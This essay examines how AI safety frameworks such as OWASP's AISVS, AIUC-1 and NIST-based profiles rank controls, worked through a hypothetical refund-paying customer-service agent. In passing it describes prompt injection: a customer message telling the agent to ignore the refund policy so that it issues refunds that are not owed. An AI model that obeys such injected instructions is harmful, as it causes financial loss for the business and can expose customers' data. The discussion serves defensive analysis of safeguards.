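# How compliance checklists rank AI safety controls, and whether the rankings hold up

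## What it means to rank a safety control

AI safety controls are measures that organisations use to prevent, detect or limit harm from their AI systems, such as a spending cap on an AI agent or a written plan for handling an incident. Standards bodies, companies and regulators collect controls into frameworks, which are published lists that organisations adopt or are assessed against. The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, from OWASP, a non-profit that writes security guidance for software, has 191 requirements, and few organisations could put that many in place at once. Frameworks therefore often sort their controls into ranks, or control tiers, with labels such as critical, mandatory, high priority, level 1 or five points.

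A retailer might use a language model as a customer-service agent that answers messages, looks up customers' records and issues refunds through a payment tool. The agent can pay a refund that isn't owed, either by mistake or because a customer tricked it, and it can show one customer's record to another. The retailer might cap the size of each refund, have an employee approve refunds, or limit which records the agent can open. *Response to Consultation* (2026), which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, includes a similar case. AIUC publishes AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents.

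Compliance software tracks which controls the retailer has, collects evidence such as configuration files and signed policies, and computes a compliance score. An auditor examines the evidence and judges whether the controls meet the framework's criteria. Some controls are documentary, such as an incident plan, which the retailer can show exists by producing it. The refund cap is a technical control, which a tester can try to break by requesting a refund above the limit. Aguardic, a software vendor, similarly divides the requirements of AIUC-1 into those that automated technical controls can enforce and those that require the right documents and processes.

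### Four meanings of a rank

Most readers will take "high priority" to mean that a control prevents more harm than the ones below it. For the refund agent, the measure would be the money saved each year or the number of customers whose records stay private. This meaning matters most to the people the agent could harm, but it is also the hardest to establish because it requires estimating losses with and without the control.

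A rank can instead give the order of work. Businesses that handle payment cards must follow a security standard called PCI DSS, and its publisher offers a guide that sorts the requirements into milestones. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Should I complete the Prioritized Approach milestones in sequential order?* (2012) explains that Milestone 1 covers the highest common risks. The work begins with finding where card data is and which parts of the network connect to it. This doesn't stop theft by itself, but a business has to find its data before it can protect it. Similarly, a log of the refund agent's payments doesn't prevent wrong refunds, but the retailer needs it to count them. A reader who takes "first" to mean "most protective" will value the log above the cap.

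A different and probably more serious mistake is to assume that only the controls ranked first are compulsory, because a business that does so will finish the early milestones and think it is compliant. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Prioritized Approach for PCI DSS 3.2* (2016) states that an organisation must meet every requirement "regardless of the order in which they are satisfied". Other bodies have also ranked controls by the order in which to adopt them, including the US standards agency NIST, which later withdrew its ranking.

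Third, a control's rank can show whether it is compulsory. AIUC-1 divides the controls under each requirement into "shoulds" and "mays". Transaction caps and limits on the data an agent can reach are shoulds. Human approval of sensitive operations is a may, a supplemental control that a company can leave out. A control might be compulsory because every company can afford it, an auditor can check it easily, or a law already requires it. None of these reasons depends on how much harm the control prevents. The shoulds also include the parts of a written plan for security breaches, such as naming a person to lead the response. A retailer who thinks the shared label means that these controls are equally valuable has no reason to pay for transaction caps before the plan.

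OWASP's levels rank controls in the fourth sense, by which systems they apply to. Level 1 is for baseline controls for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for production systems, customer-facing AI and systems that process personal data, and level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure, where sophisticated attacks are likely. The refund agent meets all three criteria for level 2, but its owner could easily read "level 1" as "the important ones" and implement only those controls. In a draft of the standard's chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, level 1 includes a spending budget for each execution. Level 2 adds a running total of spending across a chain of requests, with a hard stop when the total passes a threshold. A retailer that implemented only level 1 would lack the running total and the hard stop.

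The same draft puts human approval of financial transfers at level 1, alongside the spending budget, whereas AIUC makes approval optional. The gap exists partly because the two ranks mean different things. It also reflects some real disagreement, since level 1 is for controls that every AI system should have, and a company may skip an optional one.

### Control tiers and system risk tiers

A system risk tier is the rank of a whole AI system or use. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines such tiers for advanced AI as categories of expected harm that fix in advance which mitigations a system will receive. The best-known legal example is the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission describes as having four levels. The Act bans uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. It puts strict duties, including logging, human oversight and cybersecurity, on high-risk uses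 such as CV-sorting software and credit scoring. Chatbots fall under transparency rules, which require that people be told they are talking to a machine. Spam filters and most other applications face no new rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the chatbot duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

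The refund agent would probably fall in the transparency level. *Risk levels*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer service chatbots among the applications that face no rules or minimal ones. A refund cap can still be an important control, because the Act sorts systems by the danger to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a retailer can lose a great deal of money to an agent that threatens none of them. Likewise, a high-risk label on a hiring tool does not make each of its controls critical.

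A system's risk tier and the tier of controls chosen for it can affect each other. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Mark Beard of LRQA, a firm that sells security testing, advises companies to sort their AI systems by risk and then pick the matching OWASP level. Caputo and colleagues note that some mitigations could move a system into a lower risk tier, so its tier may depend partly on the controls it already has.

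### The refund agent in numbers

The value of a single control depends on this too. As an invented example, suppose the agent pays 40 wrong refunds a year at $5,000 each, a loss of $200,000. Leaks of customer records are a separate loss.

A $500 cap doesn't stop the 40 wrong refunds, but it reduces their total cost to $20,000, saving $180,000. An employee who approves refunds and stops 80% of the wrong ones saves $160,000, because the remaining eight cost $40,000. Tighter access to records saves $30,000 of the separate loss. A retailer choosing one control from this list would therefore rank the cap first, approval second and the access limit third.

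If the cap is already in place, only $20,000 of refund losses remain. Approval that stops 80% of them saves $16,000, about half as much as the access limit saves. Better reviewers would not change the ranking, because even one who caught every wrong refund could save no more than $20,000.

| Control | Saving with no other control | Saving after the cap | Saving after human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
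| $500 cap on refunds | $180,000 | already in place | $36,000 |
| Human approval | $160,000 | $16,000 | already in place |
| Tighter access to records | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

If the retailer starts with approval, the cap still saves $36,000 on the eight refunds the approver misses, so the cap ranks above the access limit in either order. Approval falls below the access limit when it comes after the cap, because the two reduce the same loss and whichever comes second has less left to save. The access limit reduces a different loss, so its savings don't depend on the order.

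Let L(S) be the expected yearly loss when a set of controls S is in place. The value of adding a control c is L(S) − L(S + c), which depends on S. A framework author who gives each control a single rank assumes that the order of these values is roughly the same across the organisations that will use the list.

AIUC's choice to expect the cap and leave approval optional fits these numbers well, at least for a company that has already adopted the cap. It fits badly for a wholesaler whose ordinary refunds run to $5,000, which makes a $500 cap unworkable. For that company, approval is the control worth $160,000. Some developers already treat the two controls as substitutes. In *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, the builder of a refund agent proposes a limit of $200 or the order value, an automatic pause after a run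 of errors and a receipt for every action. The aim is to make merchants comfortable removing manual approval.

The figures also rest on assumptions that may fail if a fraudster adapts. If someone who would have asked for one $5,000 refund can get ten $500 refunds from the agent instead, a cap on single refunds saves nothing in that case, and approval becomes valuable again. A limit on the running total of spending prevents this. The example also leaves out the cost of the controls. An employee who reads every refund request is a yearly expense, while a cap is mostly a setting in the payment tool, though it will delay some refunds that customers are owed.

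### From a rank to a certificate

These savings all assume that the controls work. Auditors distinguish between design effectiveness, which is whether a control would do its job if people carried it out as described, and operating effectiveness, which is whether it did its job over a period. A cap that ignores repeat refunds to the same customer is flawed in design. A well-designed cap fails in operation if an engineer switches it off during a software migration and forgets to turn it back on for three months. If wrong refunds arrive evenly through the year, ten of the 40 go out uncapped and the cap saves $135,000 instead of $180,000. Human approval is more fragile, because a tired reviewer can approve everything while every record shows that a review took place.

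An auditor can assess a control's design from configuration files and written procedures, but assessing its operation takes records from the period, often a sample of them, or a live test. In its refund illustration, AIUC asks for the tool's authorisation settings, transaction limits and call records, and then for an independent tester to attempt actions outside the agent's authority. Other checks are less demanding. For a control on audit policy, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells auditors of AI applications to begin by verifying that the company has defined policies for each cloud environment it uses, which the company can show with documents. Beard argues that governance documentation alone does not prove that AI controls work, and the point is sound even though his employer earns money from the alternative.

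A control's rank starts to affect spending when the retailer decides to seek a certificate. Its security manager loads the framework into compliance software, which lists the missing compulsory controls as open items. The retailer tends to fund these first, because one open item can hold up the certificate. The auditor then reviews the controls in scope, which leaves out any optional control the retailer did not select, even one that might have saved it a lot of money.

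In the last step of AIUC-1, external auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls, while AIUC runs recurring technical evaluations of the agent, reviews the material and issues the certificate. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes one such audit service, which covers a company's governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC distinguishes certification, which ordinarily shows conformity with specified criteria, from assurance, which is a judgement on whether the controls for a particular use are well designed and working. It says that neither guarantees safety. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance, which makes its caution more credible. A customer who sees only the certificate may miss the distinction and will not learn whether the refund agent has a human approver.

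People disagree about how far to trust the initial rankings. Some think experienced practitioners know which controls matter most, and that their pooled judgement is a good enough guide for organisations that cannot work it out alone. Others would base the rankings on evidence about attacks and losses, ranking highest the controls that counter the most common techniques or are associated with fewer and smaller claims. More sceptical critics think no general ranking can be right, because a control's value depends on the organisation, the system and the controls already in place. The harshest critics argue that rankings favour whatever is easy to document, so a written policy can outrank a safeguard that would have prevented more harm.

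## The case for ranking controls by expert judgement

Supporters of expert rankings point out that a retailer launching a refund agent next month has to choose its controls now, with very little data on how much harm most AI controls prevent. Its security manager has a fixed budget and a list such as OWASP's 191 requirements. People who attack and defend AI systems for a living can probably order that list better than a manager reading it for the first time.

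A ranking can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose a list has ten controls that cost the same, and a retailer can afford three. Three of the ten would each save the retailer $100,000 a year, and the other seven would each save $10,000. Choosing at random saves $111,000 a year on average, while an expert ranking with only two of the best controls in its top three saves $210,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the ranking's benefit, because real managers don't choose at random. A bank with its own security team might choose better than a public list, but a small retailer probably wouldn't.

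Experts can also rank risks that are too new to have incident data. Steve Wilson founded the OWASP project that ranks security risks in software built on language models. He told the software security company ReversingLabs that those risks were purely theoretical when the first list came out, and that 2026 was the first year with enough incident data to affect the order. A company that waited for that data would have had no ranking for about three years.

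### How experts make the rankings

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts a voluntary NIST framework for companies that develop large AI models. NIST divides its framework into short statements of outcomes called subcategories, and Barrett and colleagues give 11 of them high priority. These include setting limits on acceptable risk, identifying foreseeable misuse, having a way to shut down a system that misbehaves, and testing models with red teams, which are people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues call the 11 steps a minimum for anyone who uses the profile, so "high priority" mostly means "compulsory", although following the profile is voluntary.

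The group reviewed the literature and industry practice, held workshops and interviews, and took comments on public drafts. It describes the final basis for its guidance as "ultimately our own judgment". It also gives seven criteria that its guidance should meet:

- clear enough to act on
- usable at key stages of a system's life
- measurable, or at least possible to document
- compatible with other standards and regulations
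- compatible with the way companies already manage risk
- unlikely to cause harm through misunderstanding
- likely to stay useful for ten years

None of these is about how much harm a step prevents, and they apply to all the guidance in the profile, not just the 11 steps. A reader can use them to check that red-teaming is practical advice, but not to work out why red-teaming is among the 11 while plans for monitoring a system after release are not.

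The group was more careful about what it didn't know, and left most guidance on AI agents for a later version because there was too little practical experience with them. In February 2026 several of the same people published a 67-page profile for agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The profile also has high-priority subcategories. One of them, according to Speeki's *Mapping your AI risk landscape*, is to understand a system's intended uses and setting before deployment.

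OWASP's AISVS comes from a similar community process, in which anyone can propose a change through a public repository. In the introduction, OWASP explains which systems each level suits but gives no method for assigning a requirement to level 1 rather than level 2. OWASP also publishes a wiki that lists the attacks each requirement counters, how to verify the requirement and how mature the available tools are. A security manager who doubts a requirement's level can at least look up what the requirement is for.

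The Australian government's technical standard for AI has 148 criteria, each labelled "required" or "recommended". The totals for each stage are below.

| Stage | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Whole lifecycle | 14 | 12 |
| Design | 13 | 4 |
| Data | 9 | 18 |
| Train | 15 | 5 |
| Evaluate | 15 | 4 |
| Integrate | 0 | 3 |
| Deploy | 3 | 8 |
| Monitor | 14 | 4 |
| Decommission | 7 | 0 |
| **Total** | **90** | **58** |

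The Australian labels order almost as many pairs of criteria as two labels can, even though the top tier holds 61% of the criteria. One criterion ranks above another only when their labels differ, which is true of 90 × 58 = 5,220 of the 10,878 possible pairs, or 48%. An equal split would order the most pairs, 5,476.

The problem is that too many criteria are required. An agency with the staff to meet 30 criteria this year learns that it can postpone 58, and gets no help in choosing 30 from the 90 required ones. If only 11 criteria were required, the labels would order just 14% of the pairs, but the agency would know where to start. A large top tier can still work as a legal minimum, but the argument from limited budgets is about agencies that can't meet the whole minimum at once, and for them it is a poor guide.

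The Australian labels also conflict with Berkeley's. The Australian standard only recommends red-team testing and a mechanism for returning to the last stable version of a system after a failure, but it requires assessing environmental impact and keeping compliance records after shutdown. Some of the difference comes from the audience, since Barrett and colleagues write mainly for developers of the most capable models, whereas the Australian standard covers ordinary government systems. But attackers target ordinary systems too, so I don't expect audience to explain all of it.

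### OWASP's votes

OWASP's top-ten lists rank risks, not controls. Practitioners vote on the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, and before 2026 their judgement alone determined the order. OWASP (2026) then tested that judgement against real incidents. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail.

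Invicti, a company that sells security testing, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the practitioner vote kept three quarters of the weight in the ranking and incident data got one quarter. The project leaders worried that one noisy year of data could override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. At a quarter of the weight, incident data can still change a risk's rank when it differs widely from the vote.

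The vote and the incident data differed most on two risks. One was prompt injection, an attack in which someone puts instructions into the text that a model reads, such as a customer message that tells the refund agent to ignore the refund policy. Voters ranked it first, but on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

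This explanation is plausible, and if it's right, asking experts has a real advantage, because they see the attacks that their defences stop. But a risk that experts overrate would also leave few incidents, so one could defend the vote this way even if the experts were wrong. To tell an overrated risk from a well-defended one, OWASP would need figures on attempted attacks, or on incidents at companies with weak defences.

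Misinformation, where a model gives a wrong answer that people or other software then act on, had the opposite pattern. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents, and it finished seventh. Invicti suggests that many teams still judge this risk by how people used chatbots in the past. Security specialists may also think less often about failures that involve no attacker, such as a refund agent that misreads the returns policy and pays out money.

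The published weights don't fully explain the final order. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the incident data, so if OWASP had averaged ranks, its score would have been at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti describes disclosure of sensitive information as the one risk on which the vote and the data fully agree. If it came second in both, its score would be 2 and it would have taken first place, but it finished second. OWASP may have averaged scores instead, so that a big lead in the vote could outweigh a low incident score, or the project leaders may have made their own adjustment.

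OWASP's list for agents relies more on review. OWASP (2025) credits over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers, followed by a board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, report thousands of comments on the drafts but describe no vote or formula for ordering the risks. They attach a named case to six of the ten risks. One case shows that a risk is real but doesn't help much in deciding where to rank it.

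A company can't derive its controls directly from either list. Practitioners have ranked prompt injection first for three years in a row, but Wilson says the community originally thought careful developers could largely avoid it, as they can with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. That turned out to be false, so the experts misjudged how well the controls would work, even if they were right about the size of the risk.

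The 2026 edition advises companies to assume that someone will fool the model and to limit what it can do when that happens. For the refund agent, this favours the refund cap over a filter that looks for malicious messages, although the filter is the most obvious match for the top risk. However, Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system's freedom to act also limits its ability to find and close its own security gaps.

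### What a survey of 272 experts found

A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds. Experts answer anonymously, see the other answers and the reasons for them, and can then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study on 24 AI risks between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds.

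For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. These are the five risks with the highest average severity if nobody adds new safeguards.

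| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The first and fifth risks are 0.05 points apart on a five-point scale. A list numbered from one to five would hide how close they are, and a company might fund the first and skip the fifth. The order also depends on the question. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to pick the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, though it was twentieth by severity. No risk was picked by more than 27% of the experts.

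The study comes closest to rating controls in a second scenario, in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for competitive dynamics. But the experts received only that brief description, so one expert might have imagined strict licensing and another some extra testing. Because the estimates cover an unspecified bundle of measures, nobody can use them to choose between red-teaming and incident reporting. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask which mitigations work.

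The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups, such as AI users and developers, are to each risk. They reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", but in 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". If judgements about controls follow the same pattern, which is a guess, experts could agree on a short list of essential controls but not on how to rank the rest. That would favour something like Berkeley's 11 steps over a complete ranking of 191 requirements.

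### Why agreement can mislead

Experts can agree and still be wrong, as they were about how easily developers could prevent prompt injection. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

Experts who exaggerate risks change the ranking only if they exaggerate some more than others. If every expert doubles the size of every risk, the order stays the same. Uneven exaggeration is more likely when specialists rate only their own fields, because a field full of pessimists will push its risk up the list.

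Large panels help less when their members share sources, because their errors tend to be correlated. Suppose every expert's error has the same variance and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging the judgements of n experts is then as good as averaging those of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three independent experts. Adding another 100 would barely change this number.

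Nobody has measured this correlation for AI controls, but the groups clearly overlap. Four of the Berkeley profile's eight authors also co-wrote the Delphi study, and many of the study's co-authors took part in it as experts. Apostol Vassilev of NIST sat on the review board for OWASP's agent list and commented on the Berkeley work, which builds on NIST's framework. This overlap isn't improper in a small field, but it means that when two of these lists agree, the second adds less confirmation than a list from an independent group would.

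Adding data doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In *OWASP Top 10 lists are art not science*, Miessler argues that vendors have submitted highly skewed data to OWASP projects, because each vendor looks for the kinds of vulnerability that suit its business and training. The 2026 list for language models avoids that fault by using public databases. Miessler's point still gives some support to expert judgement, because an openly subjective ranking may mislead people less than one based on biased data.

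A more basic problem is that surveys can measure approval when readers want to know about effects. Suppose 98 of 100 experts say companies should have a written incident plan, and 85 say they should cap refunds. The plan ranks higher, partly because it's cheap and hard to object to. Yet all the experts might believe that the cap saves ten times as much money, and the 15 who voted against it might be thinking of wholesalers with large ordinary refunds. A ranking by approval will therefore tend to favour uncontroversial controls, whether or not they prevent much harm.

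### Asking for estimates instead of labels

Defenders of expert judgement can reply that these faults come from loose questions, and that structured elicitation reduces them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a version of the Delphi method called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts give a best guess and an interval for each number in a model of how an AI system could contribute to harm, a format meant to reduce overconfidence. The same experts estimate every number in a model because many of the numbers depend on one another.

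The refund agent shows why this is better than asking whether human approval is "high priority". The retailer could ask experts what share of the 40 wrong refunds an employee would stop, first with no other control and then with the $500 cap. Suppose their best guess is 80%, with a range from 50% to 95%. Without the cap, approval saves between $100,000 and $190,000. The cap saves $180,000, so the experts can't be sure which should rank higher. Once the cap is in place, their uncertainty no longer affects the ranking, because even a perfect reviewer would save less than tighter access to records.

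Structured questions don't make the experts independent. If they have all read the same incident reports, discussion may only make them more confident in a shared mistake. But a numerical estimate is much easier to check than a label. If the experts expect eight wrong refunds a year to get past the reviewer and the retailer finds 25, the experts learn that human approval lets through more errors than they thought, and the retailer knows to trust them less next time. It's hard to see what count would show that a "high priority" label was wrong.

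The same method could work for a public framework, though the experts would have to estimate effects for several typical companies. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study on how effective and tractable different mitigations are, which would be a good place to try it.

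## The case for ranking controls by attacks and losses

If a retailer's experts predict eight wrong refunds a year and its records then show 25, those records are a better basis for ranking its controls than a vote. Some people would rank controls by such records. In their view, a control belongs near the top if attackers often use the method it blocks or if the failures it prevents are expensive, and its rank should change when either of those does.

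Suppose fraudsters cause 10 of the refund agent's 40 wrong payments and start splitting their claims to get around the $500 cap. The cap's yearly saving falls from $180,000 to $135,000. A $500 limit on each customer's running total would now save $45,000 a year, more than tighter access to records does. A retailer that studies its losses would find the split claims in its payment log and add the limit, while one that relied on a public list might have to wait for the next edition.

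To value a control this way, a company needs to know how often each kind of attack or error happens, and what each one costs with and without the control. Few organisations have these numbers for more than a handful of controls. Coverage mapping can be used instead and needs much less data. Analysts match controls to known attack techniques and count how many techniques each control addresses.

### The Community Defense Model

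The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, publishes 153 safeguards for ordinary company networks. Companies kept asking what they should do first, so its community sorted the safeguards into three implementation groups by cost and difficulty, as CIS explains. The first group contains the 56 cheapest and easiest safeguards, which CIS thinks every enterprise should adopt. A cheap safeguard isn't necessarily a useful one, and CIS built the Community Defense Model to compare the groups with data on attacks. The mapping has four steps:

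1. Choose the attack types. CIS settled on five, and one of its staff told the security company Tripwire that the analysis used 35 sources of industry threat data.
2. List the techniques in each type. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of the methods attackers use. A ransomware attack might combine a phishing email, a stolen password and the encryption of the victim's files.
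3. Map safeguards to techniques. MITRE suggests general mitigations for each technique, and in the first version CIS matched its own, more detailed safeguards to those.
4. Count the techniques that have a safeguard against them.

For the second version of the model, CIS (2021) gives these results for the first implementation group.

| Attack type | Techniques the first group covers |
|---|---|
| Malware | 77% |
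| Ransomware | 78% |
| Web application hacking | 86% |
| Insider privilege and misuse | 86% |
| Targeted intrusions | 83% |

The full set of 153 safeguards covers about 86% of ATT&CK techniques, according to CIS. The news outlet GovTech reports that the full set covers 92% of ransomware techniques, so the 97 safeguards outside the first group add only 14 percentage points.

Part of the first group's high coverage may come from the way CIS counts, so it may be weaker support for doing that group first than it looks. A safeguard adds nothing to the total if another one already covers the same technique, so almost any large group will seem to account for most of the coverage if it is counted first. Suppose that each ransomware technique with any safeguard against it has four. A random 56 of the 153 safeguards would include at least one of the four 84% of the time, and would therefore cover 0.92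 × 84% = 77% of the techniques, almost the same as the first group's 78%. If each technique had only two safeguards, a random group would cover 55%, and CIS's choice would look much better.

The first group is also at a disadvantage in this comparison because it includes inventories of a company's devices and software. Help Net Security's *Cyber defense* notes that ATT&CK may not count such groundwork as a defence, although other safeguards depend on it. CIS found that a process for configuring systems securely was the "linchpin" for all five attack types. A company can't configure laptops it doesn't know it owns, so a ranking by coverage alone could place inventories far too low.

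### Why a covered technique is not a stopped attack

A safeguard that blocks a technique one time in twenty gets the same credit as one that nearly always blocks it. The percentages also give a rare technique the same weight as one that criminals use every day, and they are calculated as if companies carry out the safeguards properly.

The bigger problem is that attackers choose their techniques. In an attack with five steps, safeguards might cover 78% of the techniques available at each step. If covered techniques always fail, and attackers pick at random and never retry, about one in 2,000 attacks succeeds (0.22⁵). If attackers instead know an uncovered technique for each step, every attack succeeds, even though coverage is still 78%.

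CIS's *Introducing the Community Defense Model* argues that a company can limit the later stages of an attack by defending against the early ones. That is reasonable for criminals who try the same method on thousands of companies, but less so for an attacker who has picked one target and has time to look for gaps.

Coverage can also change without any change in safety. CIS reports that the first group covered 79% of malware techniques in the model's first version and 77% in the second. By then CIS had revised its safeguards and started counting sub-techniques, so the drop is weak evidence about real attacks. Readers need outcome evidence, such as studies of insurance claims, to learn whether companies with a safeguard suffer fewer losses.

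Coverage mapping is still useful for finding gaps. It's important for a company to know that it has no safeguard against a common technique, even if it can't tell how many attacks one would stop.

### From attacks on networks to attacks on AI

MITRE also publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that draws on real incidents and on demonstrations by security researchers. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) links ATLAS threats to security controls from a NIST catalogue that US federal agencies already use. It covers four parts of a system: the operating environment, the software platform, the model and the training data. The guidance on a control often differs between these parts.

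In one of their examples, the owner of a model that changes after exposure to sensitive information must treat the model itself as sensitive, because a user may be able to extract the information with the right questions. A retailer that trains its refund agent on customer records therefore has to guard the model as carefully as the records. If the agent only looks up records through a tool and the model never changes, guarding the model does much less for customers' privacy. A single rank for "access control" would hide this difference.

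Kressel and colleagues wrote SAFE-AI to help security teams select and assess controls. They single out the controls that matter especially for AI but don't rank them. Someone could rank them by counting the threats that each control addresses, as CIS does, but an attack that a researcher demonstrated once would then count as much as one that criminals use every week.

A count of attacks would also miss losses that involve no attacker. If fraudsters cause 10 of the 40 wrong refunds and the agent's mistakes cause the other 30, a perfect filter for malicious messages saves at most $50,000 of the $200,000 lost. The cap saves $180,000 if the fraudsters don't adapt to it. Kressel and colleagues recognise that accidents can do as much damage as attacks, but they exclude the reliability of AI systems from their scope.

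### What AIUC-1 makes compulsory

AIUC-1 comes closer to a ranking that reflects both attacks and losses. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author joined the AIUC-1 consortium, the standard turns ATLAS attack patterns into security requirements that an assessor can test. AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, which gives it a financial reason to learn which failures are expensive.

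The July 2026 release has 51 active requirements in six domains. Some requirements are entirely optional, and the mandatory ones contain both compulsory controls, marked "should", and supplemental controls, marked "may". Resilient Cyber lists every requirement on data and privacy, reliability, and harm to society as mandatory, while Aguardic describes the security requirements as a mix of mandatory and optional. A company's obligations also depend on its agent, because an agent that only writes text faces fewer risks than one that can run code.

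AIUC formally updates the standard every quarter, according to a statement on its website quoted in ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*. Companies must also have outside experts test their agents at least every three months for harmful answers, answers outside the agent's purpose, false answers and unauthorised use of tools. This schedule is one of the standard's best features because a retailer whose model provider releases an update in March can learn from the next round of tests, rather than next year's audit, that the agent has become easier to fool.

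The requirements have changed too. Aguardic counted 49 in an earlier version. AIUC has since added one on leaks of passwords and other credentials and one on security flaws in code that agents write. Both make sense now that many agents write software and log in to other services. In early 2026 AIUC merged the requirement to document change approvals into a broader one on accountability. It also merged the requirement to share transparency reports into an optional one on transparency documentation. A policy for sharing those documents with outsiders is now optional too. The July text gives no attack or loss data for any of these changes, so readers can't tell whether evidence prompted them.

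Human oversight is mostly voluntary. In an appendix to its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC lists the parts of AIUC-1 that correspond to the Board's recommended practice on human oversight. They are:

- human approval of sensitive tool use
- review of high-risk outputs by a person
- ways for users to pause or stop the agent
- full records of what the agent did

Each of these is either something a company "may" do or part of an optional requirement. The compulsory requirement to plan for failures lists the ability to freeze the system as an example, so a certified company will probably have some way to stop its agent. But a customer shouldn't assume that a person checks anything before the agent acts.

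For actions with serious financial or legal consequences, AIUC's submission treats human approval, limits on value, automated monitoring and escalation to a person as alternatives, to be chosen according to risk. That suits the retailer better than the wholesaler, because the wholesaler can't use a low limit. A ranking based on losses would need figures for both kinds of company, and the submission has none.

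### How much of it a document can satisfy

The audit firm Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) lists the evidence a company gathers for an assessment: policies, technical documentation, technical safeguards and testing procedures. Some shoulds require a working safeguard or a test, while others require only a policy, a plan, a written assessment, a record of a decision or another company's report. The table counts the shoulds in the July 2026 text, leaving out five requirements that AIUC's submission describes as optional or applying only when a company selects them.

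| Domain | Shoulds | A document alone can satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 13 | 5 |
| Security | 25 | 2 |
| Safety | 24 | 6 |
| Reliability | 11 | 0 |
| Accountability | 34 | 22 |
| Society | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **109** | **37** |

A company can therefore satisfy about a third of the shoulds with paperwork alone. Another 11 are about appointing outside testers or keeping records of their tests. Including them raises the total to 48, or 44%, though those records are of little use unless someone runs the tests. Both totals are approximate. Some cases, such as a quarterly review of who has access to the system, are borderline. Some of the security requirements may also be optional, and AIUC's numbered controls divide the text slightly differently.

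The documents are not spread evenly across the domains. For tool use, which matters most for the refund agent, the compulsory controls are limits on which tools the agent can call, caps on transactions, and monitoring, plus outside tests. A policy can't satisfy any of those. At the other extreme, the society domain has two requirements, to prevent cyberattacks and to prevent catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons. The only "should" in each is to provide test results from the developer of the underlying model, while detecting and blocking dangerous requests is a "may".

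Trade secret protection follows a similar pattern. The only "should" control is guidance telling people what not to share with the agent, and technical detection of leaked secrets is a "may" control.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser tells buyers to look closely at the safety and society domains, because documentation alone can satisfy some of the controls in those domains. He is clearly right about society, but the warning applies less to safety, where three of the requirements are quarterly tests by outsiders.

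### An insurer that also certifies

AIUC's founders argue that insurance will keep the standard reliable. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that AI companies' voluntary safety commitments were already weakening and that insurance offers another way to align incentives. He predicted a $500 billion market for AI agent insurance by 2030. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that the company has since raised $40 million. He argues that premiums will serve as an audit and improve companies' behavior faster than any framework document.

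An insurer could produce a very good ranking. If retailers with refund caps make smaller claims, the insurer can charge them less, and competition would push it to do so. A discount of $20,000 for a cap and $500 for a written incident plan would rank the two controls in dollars. An insurer that didn't revise its discounts when claims changed would lose money, whereas a standards body loses nothing directly when it misranks a control.

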